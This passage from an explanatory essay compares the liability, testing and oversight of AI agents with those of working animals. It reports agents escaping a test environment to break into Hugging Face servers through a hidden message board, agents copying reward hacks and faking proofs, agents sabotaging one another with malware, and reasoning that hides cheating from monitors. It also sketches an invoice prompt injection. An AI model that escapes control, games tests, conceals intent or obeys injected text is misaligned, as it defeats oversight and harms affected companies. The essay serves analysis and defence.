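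AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's share of the fault. A developer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments will often rely on the same facts, so the law's effect depends heavily on how broadly courts describe what was foreseeable. CAI (2025), a children's advocacy group that supported the bill, told the governor that the bill clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law," which suggests that the defense it removed was already weak.

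A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case behind Weinstock's Pomeranian. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page on the airline's website with the actual policy, which was that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

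Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts.

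The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, not under strict liability. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defense. The case also provides only limited guidance on agents that do harm by acting, because it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information.

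The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly includes software, so it covers AI systems, and it is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects introduced by updates under their control, including updates that change an AI model after its sale.

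This is stricter than scienter, because it does not require the manufacturer to have known of an earlier failure, but less strict than the rule for wolves, because an agent can cause harm without being defective. The directive covers only some kinds of damage, mainly injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A company whose agent pays a fraudster would have to rely on its contract or on national law. Herbosch notes that US product liability law likewise excludes purely financial losses, which are probably the most common harm from office agents.

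The directive generally does not apply to a business that only uses an agent, unless the business has substantially modified it. A cyclist injured by a defective AI system could claim against the manufacturer under the directive, but would need another legal basis to sue the company using the system.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it.

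California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards. The state also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community that a court can order someone to end. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

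OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would come to little more than $200,000 per defendant, although the court might count violations differently. The order to change its practices would probably matter much more to OpenAI.

OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports about the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

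In this case, OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set their tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. The case therefore doesn't raise the hardest question about AI agents, which is how to divide responsibility among several parties. If Hugging Face sued for its own losses, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

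The state has tried to answer that argument in advance. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Neither of the state's legal claims is based on animal law, but alleging that OpenAI knew of the danger is close to alleging scienter.

Under scienter, the keeper must have known about the danger before the harm. The complaint's opening summary does not make clear how many of the 80 losses of control happened before the break-in, and any that came later can't show what OpenAI knew in July. According to Boone, the state also cites two OpenAI reports, one disclosing that agents could disable the company's monitoring and the other finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both in the fall, so they can't show what it knew in July either. They support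 the demand for a court order, which concerns future risk, much better than the claim that OpenAI should have prevented the break-in.

The state's best evidence that OpenAI knew earlier may be its allegation that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Whether the company ignored the signs or missed them would matter a great deal under scienter, since a keeper who misses a sign does not know about the danger. It would matter less for negligence, because a careful company testing models with advanced hacking skills would have looked for those signs.

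## How AI agents differ from working animals

A legal rule about dogs can suit AI agents even if the two have little in common, because the rule mainly concerns the people around them. Methods of training, testing and stopping an animal depend much more on the animal itself. Scholars disagree about how far the comparison holds, and most of their arguments concern robots rather than agents that use language models.

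### The dispute over the analogy

In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) argues that people should compare robots to animals rather than to humans. Animals, like robots, sense their surroundings, make decisions, learn, and perceive the world differently from people. For thousands of years, people have used animals to supplement human abilities rather than replace them. Darling thinks the comparison with humans exaggerates fears of job loss and raises strange questions about who is responsible for harm. She grants that robots, unlike animals, do not feel.

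*Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky and colleagues, 2012) proposed human-animal teams as a guide for designing military robots that act as teammates. *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) sets out the premises of the comparison: neither animals nor robots can pass on information in natural language, their knowledge and abilities are limited in ways unfamiliar to people, and trusting them raises similar problems. People also have far more experience with animals than with robots, so they are better at recognizing an animal's limits.

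The premise about language no longer holds for AI agents, which can describe what they have found in ordinary sentences. Experience with animals is also less helpful than it was for simple robots, because most people know that a dog that can find a bomb can't read a timetable, but few can guess where an agent's weak spots are. Darling's point about jobs is harder to apply too, because people already do work that agents can do, such as writing software and checking invoices, while nobody could do a detection dog's job by smell.

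Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who study the ethics of technology, argue that people should not treat robots like animals. They accept that both can be trainable, helpful and dangerous, according to the University of Bergen. But they argue that robots, unlike animals, can't suffer, and that people create a robot entirely, whereas an animal's owner only trains it. They would still hold manufacturers liable because robots are somewhat unpredictable products, an argument that doesn't require comparing robots with animals.

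In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), the philosopher John Danaher replies that breeders have shaped domestic animals for generations. He also doubts that anyone fully understands a robot, since teams assemble it from existing parts and some of its software is opaque. His reply is even stronger for language models, because nobody writes out their behavior line by line and developers discover many of their tendencies by testing them, as trainers do with dogs.

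Danaher argues that behavior is the best evidence of what any other being feels, so a machine that behaved like a sentient animal would deserve similar consideration. The argument is less persuasive for a language model, because it learned from human writing and could describe pain whether or not it felt any.

Danaher's more useful point here is that an animal's moral status limits how people may control it. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. The law does not require dog owners to implant similar devices in their dogs, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. Guide dog schools may not use shock collars, but a developer can halt an agent, erase it or run the same test on it 30,000 times. If AI agents could suffer, some of these methods would be much harder to justify.

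Whether a particular practice will work for AI agents depends on narrower differences, so neither side's argument settles the question. Researchers have now measured several of these differences.

### Copies share their faults

If one detection dog misses an explosive, another may find it, because the two have different noses and histories. Their errors are probably not fully independent, though, since Karpinsky and colleagues' trial with sealed parcels suggested that dogs from one program share the gaps in its training. Direct measurements of how often dogs make the same error are hard to find.

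In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) studied models that had to infer things about their teammates, such as which convention a partner was using in the card game Hanabi. They compared the errors of one copy of a model with those of three copies observing the same teammate.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads the teammate | 32% | 11% |
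| All three copies misread the teammate | 16% | 9% |
| All three would misread the teammate if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies were more likely to make them together. When one copy of Opus was wrong, both of the others were also wrong about 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini. A company that assumed the copies erred independently would expect all three copies of Opus to fail together about once in 670 cases, but they did so once in 11.

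Errors shared between copies of an AI agent can make a job more or less likely to fail, depending on how the copies divide the work. Suppose each of two copies is wrong 20% of the time. If one checks the other and the job fails only when both are wrong, the failure rate is 4% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. But if each copy does half of a job that needs both halves to be right, fully shared errors reduce the failure rate from 36% to 20%. Copies that share errors are therefore poor at checking each other's work, though they may still work well on separate parts of a job.

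Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since nobody could be sure before the test which model was best. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so the vote discarded many correct answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

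Voting worked better for Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had several coding agents and models write the same program, then ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Shared faults are not unique to AI, since human programmers also failed together in the 1986 experiment that this one repeated. Many of the agents' shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which a company could fix by writing clearer instructions.

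In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The evidence supports this as an improvement, but a different model may still miss the same hard cases.

### Agents influence one another

A detection dog usually searches with one handler and does not know how other dogs earned their rewards. AI agents often work from shared files and messages, so one agent's misconduct can spread to others.

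*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were forbidden to write code just to pass the test and were told to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code and usually see whether the system had accepted it.

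| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The cheat may have spread because it gave agents a method that worked and because its acceptance implied that cheating was allowed. Both reasons seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected, but many still copied it. Permission alone also had an effect. Vaid told single agents that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated even though they had no cheat to copy.

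Honest teammates could reduce cheating by speaking up early. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had succeeded, but 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. Using a fresh agent also reduced cheating. On a new problem with an empty record, 39% of fresh agents that had only the earlier agent's notes cheated, compared with 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. About 32% cheated without any such exposure.

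These rates come from programming tasks designed to tempt agents to cheat, and about four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, so the rates may not apply to other office work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But not every Claude model behaves this well. In another experiment that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

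Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw cheating spread in a similar way, though they had not introduced it themselves. According to the technology site tbreak, they set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. A supervisor who checked once an hour could have missed the whole episode.

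About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Anderson reports that one agent justified continuing on the grounds that its peers were doing it. But Anderson cautions that agents probably found the others' hidden message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misconduct more than caused it.

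All this makes certifying one agent at a time less reliable. A dog that passes a test alone with its handler will usually work the same way on the job, but an agent that passes alone may behave very differently in a team. Examiners should also test each agent alongside other agents, including some that have cheated successfully.

### Prompt injection

A patrol dog answers mainly to one handler. A stranger can try to misuse it with food, noise or a guessed command, but can't give it a new job. An AI agent receives both its instructions and its information as text, so anyone who can put text where the agent will read it may be able to redirect it, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

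Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and one invoice contains hidden text, in white type on a white background, with a claim that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to send all future payments to a new account. An employee would not see this text, but the agent would read it with the rest of the invoice. The text could also include an instruction to copy it into the agent's messages to other agents. Anderson notes that since at least 2024, researchers have studied prompt injections that spread this way.

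An attacker can also hide the purpose of a task. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to separate copies of the model. A guide dog refuses to cross because it can see the car, but the danger was not visible in the tasks these copies carried out.

An agent's average error rate is poor evidence of how well it resists attack. If a prompt injection succeeds once in 200 attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model is publicly available, the attacker can also practice on another copy until he finds wording that works almost every time, whereas a patrol dog has no copy to practice on.

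Obedience training offers little protection here, because an agent that follows instructions more readily may also follow the attacker's. Limiting what a successful attack can achieve is safer, because the limits hold even if the agent is fooled. The company could block changes to bank details by any agent that reads outside messages, and have an employee confirm each change by calling a number already on file.

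### What an agent can do, and why it may refuse

A badly trained dog can hurt only the people near it. In the Harvard interview, Weinstock argues that what an AI agent could do through networks has no limit, and gives taking down a power grid as an extreme example. He adds that only a shortage of computing power and hardware limits the number of agents.

An agent that can write software when it meets an obstacle will also now handle many surprises better than a dog. Darling wrote that animals handle unexpected situations more easily than any machine, but she had less resourceful robots in mind. This resourcefulness makes agents useful, but it also makes their mistakes harder to predict.

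AI agents can act in so many ways that it is hard to train or certify them by staging hazards. Guide dog instructors can stage most of the important hazards, such as vehicles, curbs and overhead branches. An office agent might delete a file, sign a contract, publish an accusation or leak a password, and no examiner could stage every version of these. A company can reduce the hazards by giving the agent fewer permissions, but the agent will then do less work.

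An agent's refusals are also harder to interpret than an animal's. When a guide dog stops, it has probably met one of a few physical hazards or been distracted. An agent may refuse because it objects to what it sees. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents examined the fake proofs, warned their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints.

An agent may also obstruct others to protect its own task. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents sharing a codebase were told to convert it into different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage. Mirsky points out that a fully autonomous system could even reject its entire mission.

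A blind handler can reasonably assume that her guide dog has stopped for her safety, but an AI agent's user can't assume the same of a refusal. The agent might be protecting a third party, following a developer's rule or obeying an injected instruction. The user needs to ask the agent why it refused, which a dog's handler can't do.

### Can an agent's explanation be trusted?

Robots could explain simple refusals before language models became common. Mirsky credits the researchers Briggs and Scheutz with a procedure in which a robot weighs a command against its other goals and obligations, then gives the reason it declined. The explanation is reliable if the robot reports the rule its program applied. A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces the rest of its text, so the stated reason may not be the real one.

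Vaid reviews the evidence on whether models' written reasoning reveals the causes of their behavior. Two earlier studies, from 2023 and 2025, found that it can leave out the actual causes. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that read agents' reasoning and detected cheating on programming tasks. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating and stopped writing about their intention to cheat. A 2026 study found that concealment also arose when training punished only the final actions.

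An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but developers can make it less reliable by training on it. The absence of a confession is weak reassurance, as it was with Højmark and colleagues' models.

Agents that copied a cheat often wrote that the cheat was marked as accepted in the team's record. Vaid tested this explanation by changing the label while leaving the cheat the same. Copying fell, which is much better evidence that acceptance mattered than the agents' statements. Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission to cheat), seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing an unlabeled one scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap considerably, so this result adds only a little evidence.

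A user can run the same kind of test. If an agent refuses to delete a folder because it contains the only backup, she can make a second backup and ask again. If the agent still refuses, it probably had another reason as well.

Often she doesn't need to know the agent's real reason for refusing. She can check whether another backup exists, and if none does, she should keep the folder even if the agent refused for some other reason. The real reason matters more when she wants to predict what the agent will do next time. Explanations are therefore much more useful for settling a particular refusal than for deciding how far to trust the agent in the future.

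### Tests, logs and corrections

Vaid's experiments also show that AI agents are much easier to test than dogs. Vaid could change one sentence in the instructions and give the same problems to dozens of fresh agents, none of which remembered an earlier trial. Lit and colleagues had 18 dog teams and could not use the same deception twice. Running more trials lets examiners detect much rarer faults, unless the agents recognize the test and behave better because of it.

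A dog leaves no record of what it smelled. Software can log every file an agent opens and every message it sends, but the log helps only if somebody reads it. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also cleared the agents' first hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another.

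Anthropic observes that current institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. If an agent logged a million decisions a day and each took a person one minute to check, the company would need more than 2,000 full-time checkers. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, and it will miss some faults if it shares the agent's blind spots. It should also compare the logs of different copies of the agent, because a monitor that reads each log separately can miss a harmful job that someone has split among the copies.

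Developers can correct or damage every copy of a model at once. Mirsky recalls a version of ChatGPT that flattered and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI withdrew it within days and added tests for sycophancy to its quality checks. A guide dog school could not improve or worsen all its dogs that quickly.

### A one-in-a-thousand fault

Suppose a guide dog misjudges one crossing in 1,000, and an AI model that processes invoices has the same error rate. If the dog makes ten crossings a day and the model makes a million decisions a day, the dog will make one mistake every 100 days on average, while the model will make about 1,000 a day.

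| | Guide dog | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | One every 100 days | 1,000 a day |
| Time to make 3,000 decisions | 300 days | Less than five minutes |

The model makes 1,000 mistakes a day, and the dog would take about 274 years to make that many. This comparison is a little unfair, since 100,000 such dogs would together make as many mistakes a day as the model. But the dogs' mistakes would have many causes, such as one dog's fear of banners and another's poor eyesight, whereas the model's may all have the same cause.

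Suppose the model ignores the comma in amounts written in the European style, so it reads "12,50" as 1,250 and pays 100 times too much. One invoice in 1,000 uses this style. If the company then takes on many German suppliers and the share rises to 5%, the model will make 50,000 mistakes a day, even though it hasn't changed. A second copy of the model won't catch them, and a dishonest supplier who notices the fault can start writing all his invoices with commas.

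When mistakes share a cause, the fault is also easier to find and fix. An auditor who checks 3,000 random payments has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, and once she knows the cause, engineers can correct every copy. The damage depends mostly on how soon she looks. The model will have made 1,000 mistakes if the company finds and fixes the fault after a day, and 72,000 if that takes 72 days, which is how long Anthropic took to discover Claude's false police tip.

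The engineers should first try the correction on 1% of the work, or 10,000 invoices a day. About ten of those will use the European style, and an employee can check them all. She should also check a random sample of the others, in case the correction has caused a new fault.

The company needs another way to process invoices while its model is withdrawn. When a school withdraws an unsafe guide dog, one person has to use a cane for a while. If the company withdraws its model, a million decisions a day have to wait or go to another system, and managers without one will be tempted to leave the faulty model running.
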